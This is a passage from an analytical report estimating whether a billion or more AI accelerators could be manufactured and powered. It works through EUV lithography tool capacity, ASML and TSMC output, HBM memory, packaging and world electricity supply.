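packages per tool-year = (exposures per year ÷ exposures per wafer) × (good dies per wafer ÷ dies per package)

An exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the tool. The number of dies per package has changed most in recent years. It doubled between the H100 and the newer B200 and Rubin, so a tool that prints the same number of wafers now supports half as many packages.

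### The 2023 estimate, recomputed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, worked through most of this chain before the AI boom reached its present size. They argued that AI able to do nearly all human work at human cost was very unlikely by 2043, because ten separate conditions would all have to be met. They gave one of these, a huge expansion of chip and power production, a 46% chance.

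One estimate put the number of EUV tools in the world at about 150 in 2022. By the same estimate, if half of that capacity switched to making A100s and H100s, it could produce about 2 million wafers a year, and making one GPU per person would take 20 years.

The paper's inputs imply that half the fleet, 75 tools, would produce 4.4 million wafers a year, more than twice the paper's figure of 2 million. A tool that exposes 160 wafers an hour and runs 84% of the time makes 1.18 million exposures a year. At 20 exposures per wafer, that is about 59,000 finished wafers, rounded to 60,000 in the paper. At the paper's assumed 50 GPUs per wafer, half the fleet would produce 220 million GPUs a year and take 36 years to supply one to each of 8 billion people. The paper's estimate of 20 years is closer to the result for the whole fleet, 18 years, while its figure of 2 million wafers a year would imply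 80 years.

The figure of 2 million wafers a year may still be more accurate than the inputs used to calculate it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders checked it against the industry's actual production of 5 nm wafers, then the most advanced, which was also about 2 million a year. At 160 wafers an hour, 150 tools could have made almost 9 million. Some of the tools were new, or busy with memory and other processes, but the size of the gap suggests that they also ran well below their rated speed. ASML rates its tools at a standard dose of light, and chipmakers often use more for the finest layers, which takes longer. At a more cautious 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, half of the 2022 fleet would have produced 2.2 million wafers.

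### A gigawatt of Rubin

Dylan Patel gave that slower speed in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centres. To estimate the speed, he started from a data centre's power supply and worked back to the tools.

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers on the 3 nm process, 6,000 on the older 5 nm process and 170,000 wafers of memory. The 3 nm wafers need 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million in all. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies roughly five exposures per memory wafer. One EUV tool makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so a gigawatt takes a year's work from 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Those tools cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre and everything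 in it.

The number of packages a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each one uses. Nvidia rates a Rubin package at roughly 2 kilowatts, and it probably needs 3 to 4 kilowatts including its share of servers, networking and cooling. A gigawatt then runs about 300,000 packages, and one tool-year yields 86,000. Jensen Huang's figures for the OpenAI deal would give 400,000 to 500,000 per gigawatt, but he has sometimes counted dies rather than packages.

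The next table compares the estimates. It assumes 340 EUV tools at the end of 2026, because Patel counted 250 to 300 in March and ASML is adding about 65 this year. The middle column updates Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method with Patel's tool speed and a two-die package. It also assumes that a wafer holds about 65 large dies, three-quarters of which work.

| | Inputs of 2023 | Same method, late 2026 | Patel's recipe, late 2026 |
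|---|---|---|---|
| EUV tools in the world | 150 | 340 | 340 |
| Exposures per tool per year | 1.18 million | 0.59 million | 0.59 million |
| EUV exposures per package | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Packages per tool-year | 2.9 million | 0.71 million | 86,000 |
| Packages a year from half the tools | 220 million | 120 million | 15 million |
| Years to make one per person | 36 | 69 | 570 |

Patel's recipe needs eight times as many exposures per package as the simple method, mainly because it includes the other chips in the system. Nearly half of its exposures go to memory and 5 nm wafers. The 3 nm wafers also supply the general-purpose processors and network chips used alongside the accelerators.

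Even so, 55,000 wafers looks high. A gigawatt of Rubin packages contains about 600,000 large dies, which would fill only 9,000 wafers if every die worked. If half the dies failed and the supporting chips needed as many wafers as the large dies, the total would be about 37,000. But the memory would still need the same exposures, so the lower wafer count only reduces the requirement from 3.5 tools per gigawatt to 2.8. The tables here use Patel's 3.5.

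Nvidia rates Rubin at about 17,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, nearly nine times the H100. Patel's 16-bit figure of about 5,000 trillion is only five times the H100's, but Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for shorter number formats. At nine H100e per package, making a billion H100e would take about 1,300 tool-years, while making a billion packages would take about 11,700.

The following table shows how many EUV tools would have to work full time to maintain each threshold if accelerators last five years.

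| Threshold | Rubin packages a year, if it means packages | EUV tools | Rubin packages a year, if it means H100e | EUV tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 million | 230 | 2.2 million | 26 |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 2,300 | 22 million | 260 |
| 8.3 billion (one per person) | 1.66 billion | 19,000 | 184 million | 2,200 |

Today's 340 tools could maintain a billion H100e if three-quarters of them were used for nothing else. One package per person would require more than fifty times as many tools as exist today.

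### What ASML can deliver

ASML shipped 44 ordinary EUV tools in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The company expects to ship about 65 in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) said it was planning 30% more capacity for 2027 and investigating another 30% for 2028, which would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028. These numbers exclude its newest machines, called High-NA, which print finer detail.

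As of October, ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028 and is looking for ways to go beyond 110. Its order book for 2027 was nearly full by July, and orders for 2028 are coming in. Some customers have expressed interest in ordering for 2029 and 2030, but IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) notes that ASML disclosed nothing about the size or timing of such orders.

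Patel's forecast in March was lower. He expected 70 tools in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, for a total of about 700 tools in 2030. ASML's current plan would reach that rate two years earlier. The world had about 275 tools at the beginning of 2026, and under ASML's plan it would have around 750 by the end of 2030 if output stays at 110 a year after 2028.

If all 750 made nothing but AI systems, they could equip about 214 gigawatts a year by Patel's recipe, which is 64 million Rubin packages or 580 million H100e. At that rate, making a billion H100e would take less than two years. If each package lasted five years, the number in use would level off at about 320 million. Sam Altman has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of this output. That would give OpenAI 16 million packages a year, enough to maintain a stock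 of 78 million, not far short of the 100 million in his July 2025 post.

Faster tools could raise these totals considerably. Patel acknowledges that his figure of 75 wafers an hour leaves out recent improvements. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260. It also sells upgrades for tools already in factories. If the average tool in 2030 ran at 150 wafers an hour, and the lower estimate of 2.8 tools per gigawatt were correct, the fleet could make about 160 million packages a year, still short of the 200 million needed to maintain a billion. The fleet could pass 200 million if every tool ran at its full rated speed, but phones, computers and cars would get no advanced chips.

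Package sales also can't keep growing at their long-run rate for many more years without faster tools or smaller packages. At 1.6-fold growth a year, sales would rise from 10 million in 2025 to more than 64 million in 2029.

### Why ASML can't simply double its output

An EUV tool has four main parts: a light source, a stage that moves the mask carrying the circuit pattern, a stage that moves the wafer, and the optics between them. A laser makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin. Glass would absorb EUV light, so the tool steers it with mirrors, about 18 per machine by Patel's count. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors from many extremely thin layers. The mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times the force of gravity, yet each layer of the chip has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

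Each part has its own chain of specialised suppliers, more than ten thousand in total. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on the optics, and it can't train more of them quickly. ASML also has to build each tool, take it apart, fly it to the customer and test it again there. More than a year passes between order and delivery, according to cash.ch's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an*.

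Because of these long lead times, one cautious forecast can hold back production a year later. In 2025, ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion tools, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, than customers turned out to want. As a result, ASML delivered few of them in the first half of 2026. Patel says there is similar caution all along the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic order chips for the growth they expect, Nvidia plans for a little less, and companies further down the chain plan for less still, because they remember earlier booms that ended in a glut.

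High prices alone haven't removed such delays in the past. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the chip shortage that hit carmakers after 2020. Carmakers lost production of about 11 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue in 2021, and the chip industry still took about three years to catch up. The scarce chips were mostly older, simpler ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an order for 10 million GPUs would take three to five years, because TSMC would have to build new factories. For a billion GPUs, they thought the world would also have to train more engineers and build the machines that make chipmaking tools.

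But ASML has raised its output faster than this history would suggest. Going from 44 tools in 2025 to 110 in 2028 would be a 2.5-fold increase. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet told investors on a July call that both planned increases would fit into existing buildings, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML has also started on a second site in the Netherlands and expects to complete the site's first phase in 2029. On the same call, finance chief Roger Dassen said that the tools due in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 tools, because there will be more of them and they will be faster.

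ASML could therefore double its yearly output in two or three years, though not in one. The number of tools in factories would grow more slowly than output, because most of them were installed in earlier years. It would rise about 25% a year, from 340 at the end of 2026 to 535 at the end of 2028.

### TSMC's factories

TSMC can make about 150,000 wafers a month on its 3 nm process, according to a rough figure that Patel's interviewer used. That is 1.8 million a year, enough for 33 gigawatts of Rubin systems by Patel's figures. If TSMC used the process for nothing else, it could supply about 10 million Rubin packages a year. The whole industry sold about that many accelerators in 2025, but 10 million Rubin packages would be equivalent to 90 million H100s.

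The line also makes other chips, including accelerators for Google and Amazon. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to have more than 70% of the line's wafers by 2027. Patel says Nvidia got this share partly by committing early to orders it couldn't cancel. In his reconstruction, TSMC was sold out when Google asked for more TPUs in late 2025, and could offer only 5 to 10% more for 2026.

TSMC spent about $100 billion on factories and equipment over three years, roughly $30 billion in each of the first two and $40 billion in the third. In an interview, SemiAnalysis put the planned spending of the four largest American cloud companies at about $600 billion for 2026 alone. The cloud companies could easily pay for more factories, but TSMC would bear the loss if demand fell. A new chip factory takes two or three years to build, while Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months.

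This caution affects who gets chips as well as how many TSMC makes. Patel says TSMC would rather give Amazon wafers for general-purpose processors than for accelerators, because TSMC expects the processor market to grow more steadily.

### An earlier range for 2030

The 2025 paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the industry will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. It extends recent production for five years at the slowest and fastest growth rates that Sevilla and colleagues considered feasible in an earlier study. The lower bound starts with 2 million chips a year and grows 1.3-fold annually. The upper bound starts with 4.5 million and doubles every year.

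The lower bound is already out of date, because it was based on an estimate of Nvidia's H100 production alone, and the industry's sales passed the bound in 2025. The starting point for the upper bound seems slightly too high, because it adds half a million H100s from 2023 to an assumed 4 million from 2024 and treats the sum as one year's output. Starting with 4 million would give an upper bound of 128 million.

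Whether factories could make 144 million chips depends on what is in each package. At Rubin's size, they would need about 1,700 EUV tools, more than twice the likely number in 2030. An H100 has half as many large dies as Rubin and 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 288. Scaling Patel's recipe down to that size gives about 2.7 exposures per package, so 144 million packages would need about 650 tools. A billion H100-sized packages in service would need 900 tools, compared with 2,300 for Rubin. But designers have been moving towards larger packages because data passes much faster between dies in one package than between packages.

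### Ways round the limit

Moving chipmaking capacity away from phones is the quickest way to make more accelerators, and AI companies have already taken much of that capacity. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia used only about 0.5% of the world's most advanced wafers, which in theory left room for a hundredfold increase. Patel now thinks that no more capacity can be taken from phones and PCs, but by his own figures some seems to remain. He expected America to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, making the chips for it would occupy 70 tools, a fifth of the world's total. Data centres in other countries occupy more, but many of the remaining tools must still be making phone and PC chips.

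Even if the world stopped making phones that cost more than $200, that would free only enough silicon for about 37 million B200-sized packages a year. Patel predicted in March that phone sales would fall to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027, well below IDC's more recent forecast. But he expected sales of cheap phones to fall the most, and making fewer of those would free few of the wafers that accelerators need.

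Samsung and Intel could take orders that TSMC turns away. This would help designers who can't get wafers, but it would add less to the world total, because both companies buy their EUV tools from ASML and the estimates above already count those tools. Samsung and Intel may gain more from High-NA machines, which need only one exposure for some patterns that now take several. Intel has used High-NA tools to make some of its laptop processors. Both companies plan to use them more widely in 2028, while TSMC is waiting until 2030 or 2031.

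Older processes use almost no EUV. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, came from a 7 nm process that relied on DUV tools, and Patel's interviewer suggested that such lines could supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts. Patel agreed that this might happen if computing became valuable enough, but he warned that the chips would perform worse than expected from their specifications. Large models run across many accelerators, and every transfer between packages takes time and energy, so spreading a model over more and weaker chips slows it down. For example, he put Blackwell about 20 times ahead of the H100's generation on some inference tasks, although its arithmetic is only two or three times faster. This example supports only part of his case. He also says that the two generations use the same process node, so much of the gain must come from networking and design, and some of that would carry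 over to a new 7 nm chip.

Using older processes would help much more in reaching a target counted in packages than one counted in H100e. If TSMC has about as much capacity at 7 nm as at 3 nm, as the interviewer assumed, it could make up to 88 million single-die packages a year at 7 nm, before setting aside any wafers for supporting chips. The A100, a 7 nm chip, performs about 0.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, so 88 million of them would add only about 28 million H100e. Making them would also leave no 7 nm capacity for TSMC's current customers.

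Chinese factories depend on older processes because export controls keep EUV tools out of the country. They make 7 nm chips with DUV machines bought from ASML, which still gets about 20% of its sales from China. Patel expects China to produce its own DUV tools by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number a guess. He thinks China will also have working EUV tools by then, but not in large numbers. ASML took five to seven years to get from working EUV tools to mass production. A large Chinese contribution therefore seems more likely in the mid-2030s. Until then, Chinese production would increase the number of packages more than their combined computing capacity.

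Elon Musk has said he wants a plant making a million wafers a month, more than any company now makes on a single process. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer and Patel's tool speed, such a plant would need about 400 EUV tools, more than the world will have at the end of 2026. At $300 to 400 million each, they would cost $120 to 160 billion. Even if ASML made 110 tools a year, a rate it may reach in 2028, it would need more than three and a half years of its entire output to equip the plant.

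## Can memory and packaging keep up?

Memory limits accelerator production more than packaging does, and probably will until about 2030. Buyers wanted enough HBM in 2026 for about 15 million Rubin packages. Keeping a billion of those packages in service would take 13 times that 2026 demand every year, while keeping a billion H100e in service would take only 1.5 times the 2026 demand. Packaging held back production in 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity several-fold.

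### Why accelerators need stacked memory

To generate each new fragment of text, an accelerator reads the model's parameters and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far and grows with it. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that most inference therefore runs only as fast as the memory can deliver data. Agents add to the load because their working text can run to hundreds of thousands of fragments.

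HBM is fast mainly because it sends data over many wires in parallel. One stack of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's B300, has more than a thousand connections to the processor. A circuit board can't fit that many wires in so little space, so the stack and the processor sit on an interposer, usually a thin layer of silicon with fine wiring. The stacks also have to sit right against the processor, and only two of its four edges are free for them. Because there is little room for more stacks, manufacturers add memory by putting more chips in each one.

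HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. To turn DRAM into HBM, manufacturers etch vertical holes through the memory dies and fill them with metal, so power and data can reach the layers above. They grind the wafers thin, add tiny metal bumps, and stack 8 or 12 memory dies on a base die.

The holes take up space. In one comparison by Patel and colleagues, an ordinary SK Hynix memory die stored 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and an HBM3 die stored 0.16, so the same data needed 1.85 times as much silicon. Stacking adds losses, because one bad bond can ruin a whole stack. If 99% of bonds succeed, about 92% of eight-layer stacks work and 89% of twelve-layer ones. Flaws in the wafers themselves probably cause even greater losses.

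A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). The paper forecasts that the ratio will approach four with HBM4, the type in Rubin, and rise further with HBM4E in 2027. Its percentages also imply that buyers wanted about 50 billion gigabytes of DRAM in 2026, including 4.3 billion gigabytes of HBM. HBM was about 9% of the gigabytes demanded but needed roughly a quarter of the wafers. Demand exceeded supply, so actual output was somewhat lower, but these totals are close enough to use as estimates of a year's production.

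### What held back production in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's advanced logic, HBM and packaging went to the four largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It added the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to its counts of chips sold, then multiplied by the silicon, memory and packaging that each chip model needs, allowing for defects. It compared the totals with world supply two to four months before the chips were sold, when factories would have been making the parts.

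In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of HBM, measured by value, and over 90% of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the 3 to 5 nm wafers used to make processor dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a later version of the analysis, puts their share of logic at about 11% and of packaging at 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded, and finds that they took nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025. These figures leave out Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and other designers, so AI's total share was higher.

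Designers who wanted more logic wafers could outbid phone makers for them, but there was almost nobody left to outbid for HBM and packaging, so more accelerators had to wait for new capacity. This is good evidence that memory and packaging, not EUV tools, held back growth in 2025. HBM also accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in the four designers' component spending that year.

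Spare capacity for making logic chips is disappearing because the newest accelerators have all moved to TSMC's 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues expected AI chips, including supporting processors and network chips, to take just under 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They calculated that giving accelerators a quarter of the phone makers' 3 nm wafers in 2026 would produce only about 700,000 more Rubin packages, each of which would still need HBM.

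### How packaging caught up

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' reports. At the end of 2023, TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month with CoWoS, its main advanced packaging method. Capacity rose to between 35,000 and 40,000 a year later and between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026, about seven times the 2023 figure.

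Packaging can grow this fast partly because it doesn't need EUV tools, since the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a processor. Other companies can also do the work. Nvidia turned to the packaging firm Amkor for H200s meant for China, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's rival method for some of their chips. In *Tech Forum 2025*, the research firm DIGITIMES projected that companies other than TSMC would have 31% of this kind of packaging capacity by the end of 2026, up from 26% two years earlier.

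A billion packages would still require far more packaging capacity. In 2025, about 600,000 packaging wafers yielded roughly 10 million accelerators, or 17 per wafer. At that ratio, TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026 would support 20 million packages a year, a tenth of the number needed each year to maintain a billion. The shortfall is larger for Rubin-sized packages because fewer fit on a wafer. But TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines before there are enough logic wafers and memory to fill them.

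### The memory in a billion packages

Each generation of Nvidia accelerator has carried at least as much memory as the one before, and usually more.

| Accelerator | Year | HBM per package (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 80 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 |
| B300 | 2025 | 288 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | 1,024 |

Epoch AI tracks the total bandwidth of HBM but not its capacity. The AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, which has grown 4.1-fold a year. Most accelerators carry 20 to 35 gigabytes of HBM for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, so those chips hold around 2 billion gigabytes.

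A billion Rubin packages would hold 288 billion gigabytes of HBM. At 2026 rates, the world would need nearly six years to make that much DRAM of all kinds, or 67 years to make that much HBM. The table below shows the HBM needed each year to maintain each threshold with Rubin packages that last five years.

| Threshold | HBM a year if it means packages (billion GB) | Compared with 2026 | HBM a year if it means H100e (billion GB) | Compared with 2026 |
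|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5.8 | 1.3 times | 0.6 | 0.15 times |
| 1 billion | 58 | 13 times | 6.4 | 1.5 times |
| 8.3 billion (one per person) | 478 | 111 times | 53 | 12 times |

The targets in H100e are easier to meet partly because Rubin has less memory relative to its computing power than the H100 does, with 32 gigabytes per H100e compared with 80. Counting in H100e therefore overstates Rubin's inference performance, since a chip that is short of memory can't use all its computing power.

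A billion packages looks even further off when measured in wafers. HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the HBM in each Rubin package uses as many wafers as 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory. In Nvidia's standard rack, every two Rubin packages also share a general-purpose processor with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, or 768 per package. This helps explain why Dylan Patel allows 170,000 memory wafers for each gigawatt. If the world's memory factories supplied only these racks, leaving no memory for phones or other computers, their 2026 capacity would equip a little over 30 million packages a year, enough to maintain a stock of about 160 million.

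HBM output could grow several-fold by 2030. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, from the analyst blog mkwsemiconductors, puts HBM at 11% of all DRAM bits and projects about 20% within four years. *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, from the blog Borecraft, reports mid-teens percentage growth in total DRAM bits for 2026. If that growth continued, the world would make about 87 billion gigabytes of DRAM in 2030, including 17 billion of HBM. That is enough HBM for about 60 million Rubin packages, close to the 64 million a year that the EUV tools of 2030 could supply. Both estimates are rough, so the close match is partly luck.

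The same 17 billion gigabytes of memory would supply only 17 million Rubin Ultra packages, but more than 200 million packages with 80 gigabytes each, the amount in an H100. That would be enough to maintain a stock of one billion 80-gigabyte packages.

### New memory factories

SK Hynix had 58% of the HBM market by revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each. In September, TrendForce (2026) reported industry estimates that put SK Hynix and Samsung at 150,000 to 200,000 HBM wafers a month each, three to four times Micron's level. Their main projects open over several years.

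| Company | Site | What it will do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, South Korea | Package and test HBM | End of 2027 |
| Micron | Idaho, US | Make DRAM wafers | 2027 at the earliest |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Make DRAM wafers | 2028 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | Make HBM | 2028 |
| SK Hynix | Indiana, US | Package and test HBM | Third quarter of 2029 |

Most of these dates come from Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. The Indiana plant won't add to the supply of memory wafers, because SK Hynix will ship the plant's wafers from South Korea (The Business Times, *SK Hynix starts work on US$4 billion Indiana AI memory hub*). SK Hynix is also spending 35.2 trillion won on the second phase of its Korean chip factories, part of a 54.3 trillion won ($38 billion) programme that runs through 2031.

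CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could become a fourth large supplier. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected its capacity for etching the vertical holes to match Micron's by the end of the year. But CXMT was starting with HBM2, which is several generations behind the memory Nvidia uses.

Expanding memory production requires specialized machines as well as buildings. Hanmi, a South Korean company, was until late 2024 the only supplier of the machines that bond SK Hynix's memory stacks. After SK Hynix placed a large order with a rival, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers in April 2025. They returned only after SK Hynix ordered from Hanmi again. Memory factories also need EUV tools, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's.

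Kwak Noh-Jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, said in August 2026 that he expected the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029*. The chairman of its parent group had said in March that wafer supply was more than 20% short of demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years.

SK Hynix benefits when customers believe such forecasts, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

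Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) found in *Memory Mania* that earlier memory booms usually peaked and turned into slumps within one or two years, as manufacturers all expanded at once. After the shortage of 1993 and 1994, companies announced about 50 new chip factories and memory prices fell by more than 60%. Patel, Wang and Xie expect the present boom to last longer. DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, compared with about a hundredfold growth per decade in the past, so manufacturers now depend more on new factories to raise output.

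Investors are less confident than Kwak. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since their mid-year peak, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow. If spending does slow, the shortage could end before 2030 without the world having built the memory for billions of accelerators.

### Dearer phones and computers

Memory makers have moved production towards HBM, which has left less ordinary memory for everyone else. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that the combined price of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of the year. It expected computer prices to rise 17% and computer shipments to fall 10.4%, with consumers keeping their computers 20% longer and businesses 15% longer. It also forecast an 8.4% fall in phone shipments, which looks optimistic next to IDC's later figure of 14%.

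Diverting memory production from consumer devices to accelerators wouldn't supply many accelerators. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free about 3.5 billion gigabytes of memory, equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. But HBM4 needs about four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, so the freed wafers would yield less than 0.9 billion gigabytes of it, enough for about 3 million Rubin packages.

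Memory makers also need extra tools to make the vertical holes before they can switch lines to HBM. The shortage has given them less reason to switch, because ordinary memory became so expensive in 2026 that its profit margins caught up with HBM's. Accelerator designers may therefore have to pay more for HBM in 2027 to get additional wafers.

### Designs that need less HBM

An accelerator needs less HBM if the model takes up less space. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory the parameters need, sometimes with little loss of quality. Operators can also move parts of the key-value cache to ordinary memory when a conversation is idle. Or they can process long prompts on chips with cheaper memory, because that task depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth.

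So far, developers have used such savings to run larger models and longer conversations. Patel and colleagues describe how each increase in HBM led developers to relax their memory-saving techniques until they ran short again. Suppliers expect this to continue. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that custom accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, will need 35 times as much HBM in 2028 as in 2024, and that the amount per chip will rise almost fivefold.

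Some designers leave out HBM and keep the model in SRAM, a type of memory built into the processor die. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up far more silicon per gigabyte than HBM. Groq's first inference chip has only 0.23 gigabytes of it, so a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would need more than 4,000 chips. Groq used an older 14 nm process that doesn't require EUV, so factories could make many of these chips without competing for HBM or 3 nm wafers, but a person with one chip could run only a very small model.

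## Could a billion or more accelerators be powered and cooled?

A billion of Nvidia's Rubin packages and their supporting equipment would use about 90% as much electricity as the world generates. Enough Rubins to provide a billion H100e of computing power would use about 10%, or roughly three years of forecast growth in electricity supply.

### From the chip to the data centre

The H100's 700-watt rating is the most power the chip should draw over a sustained period. It excludes servers, networking, cooling and the power lost in converting the voltage. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws about twice the combined rating of its chips, so each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts in total. Epoch's 2024 figure of 1.7 kilowatts was an upper estimate.

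Newer systems have a little less overhead. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell packages, which Nvidia rates at up to 1,200 watts each, and the rack draws about 120 kilowatts. That is about 1.7 kilowatts per package, including the processors and network links inside the rack. If cooling, power conversion and the rest of the network add another quarter, the total is about 2.1 kilowatts, within the range that Jensen Huang's figures for the OpenAI deal imply.

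The table uses 3.3 kilowatts for Rubin, which corresponds to 300,000 packages per gigawatt.

| Package | Chip rating (W) | All-in power (kW) | H100e per package | All-in power per H100e (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 1 | 1,400 |
| Blackwell, in a GB200 rack | 1,200 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 840 |
| Rubin | 2,000 | 3.3 | 9 | 370 |

From the H100 to Rubin, the power needed per H100e fell by almost three-quarters, while the power needed per package more than doubled. Better chips therefore make it easier to power a given number of H100e but harder to power a given number of packages, unless designers start building smaller packages.

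The largest data centres show a similar gain in efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity every seven months. Power has grown about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.3-fold, so each watt does about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier.

### The thresholds in watts

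The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 3.7 terawatts (TW), or 3,700 gigawatts. The next table compares each threshold with that average, assuming every accelerator runs constantly at full power.

| Threshold | H100 packages | Rubin packages | H100e supplied by Rubins |
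|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 140 GW (4%) | 330 GW (9%) | 37 GW (1%) |
| 1 billion | 1.4 TW (38%) | 3.3 TW (90%) | 370 GW (10%) |
| 8.3 billion (one per person) | 11.6 TW (3.1 times) | 28 TW (7.5 times) | 3.1 TW (83%) |

The world generates about 450 watts of electricity per person. Giving everyone an H100 would add 1,400 watts each and quadruple the total. Americans use about 1,400 watts each, counting offices and factories as well as homes, so one H100 per person would double their electricity use. India used only about 120 watts per person in 2025, based on growth forecasts in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so it would need more than ten times as much electricity.

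An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). An H100 running around the clock uses 34, and a Rubin uses 80. Ostrovsky also estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, so a day's electricity for one H100 would be enough to answer about 56,000 such messages.

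Even the largest number in the table is far below the "petawatt" that TechRadar gave for Greg Brockman's 10 billion GPUs. TechRadar may have confused power with energy, since 10 billion H100s would draw 14 TW, or about 120 petawatt-hours a year.

Assuming that accelerators always run at full power probably overstates their electricity use, because data centres rarely run at capacity. The International Energy Agency expects data centres of all kinds to have about 240 gigawatts of capacity in 2030 and to use 1,000 terawatt-hours that year. That is an average of 114 gigawatts, less than half their capacity. New sites fill with servers gradually, and operators often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

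If accelerators ran at half load too, a billion H100s would average 0.7 TW. But the hardware would rarely be idle if it ran the always-on agents Brockman had in mind. Power companies also have to build for peak demand, whatever the average.

### A cap set by one per cent of world power

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses world electricity to estimate how much AI computing could exist. Shiller, who works at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, wants to know how many AI systems with mind-like traits the world might run.

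Shiller assumes that the world generates 30,000 TWh of electricity a year and that each chip draws 700 watts, the rating of Nvidia's B100, a lower-power version of the B200. He says all that electricity could run "billions" of B100s. By his inputs, the figure is 4.9 billion, or 49 million for 1% of the electricity. He concludes that if AI had 1% of world power and chips became no more efficient, capacity could not exceed about 10²³ operations per second.

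The calculation leaves out cooling, servers and networks. Including them halves the number of chips to about 24 million, or 43 million H100e. The world already had 31 to 33 million H100e by mid-2026, about three quarters of that limit.

Shiller doesn't treat 1% as a real ceiling. He notes that energy efficiency improves by around 40% a year, which matches the rate at the largest data centres, and that the world keeps adding power stations. He thinks there could be enough power for 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations per second even without much better chips, and that power is not obviously a major limit below that level.

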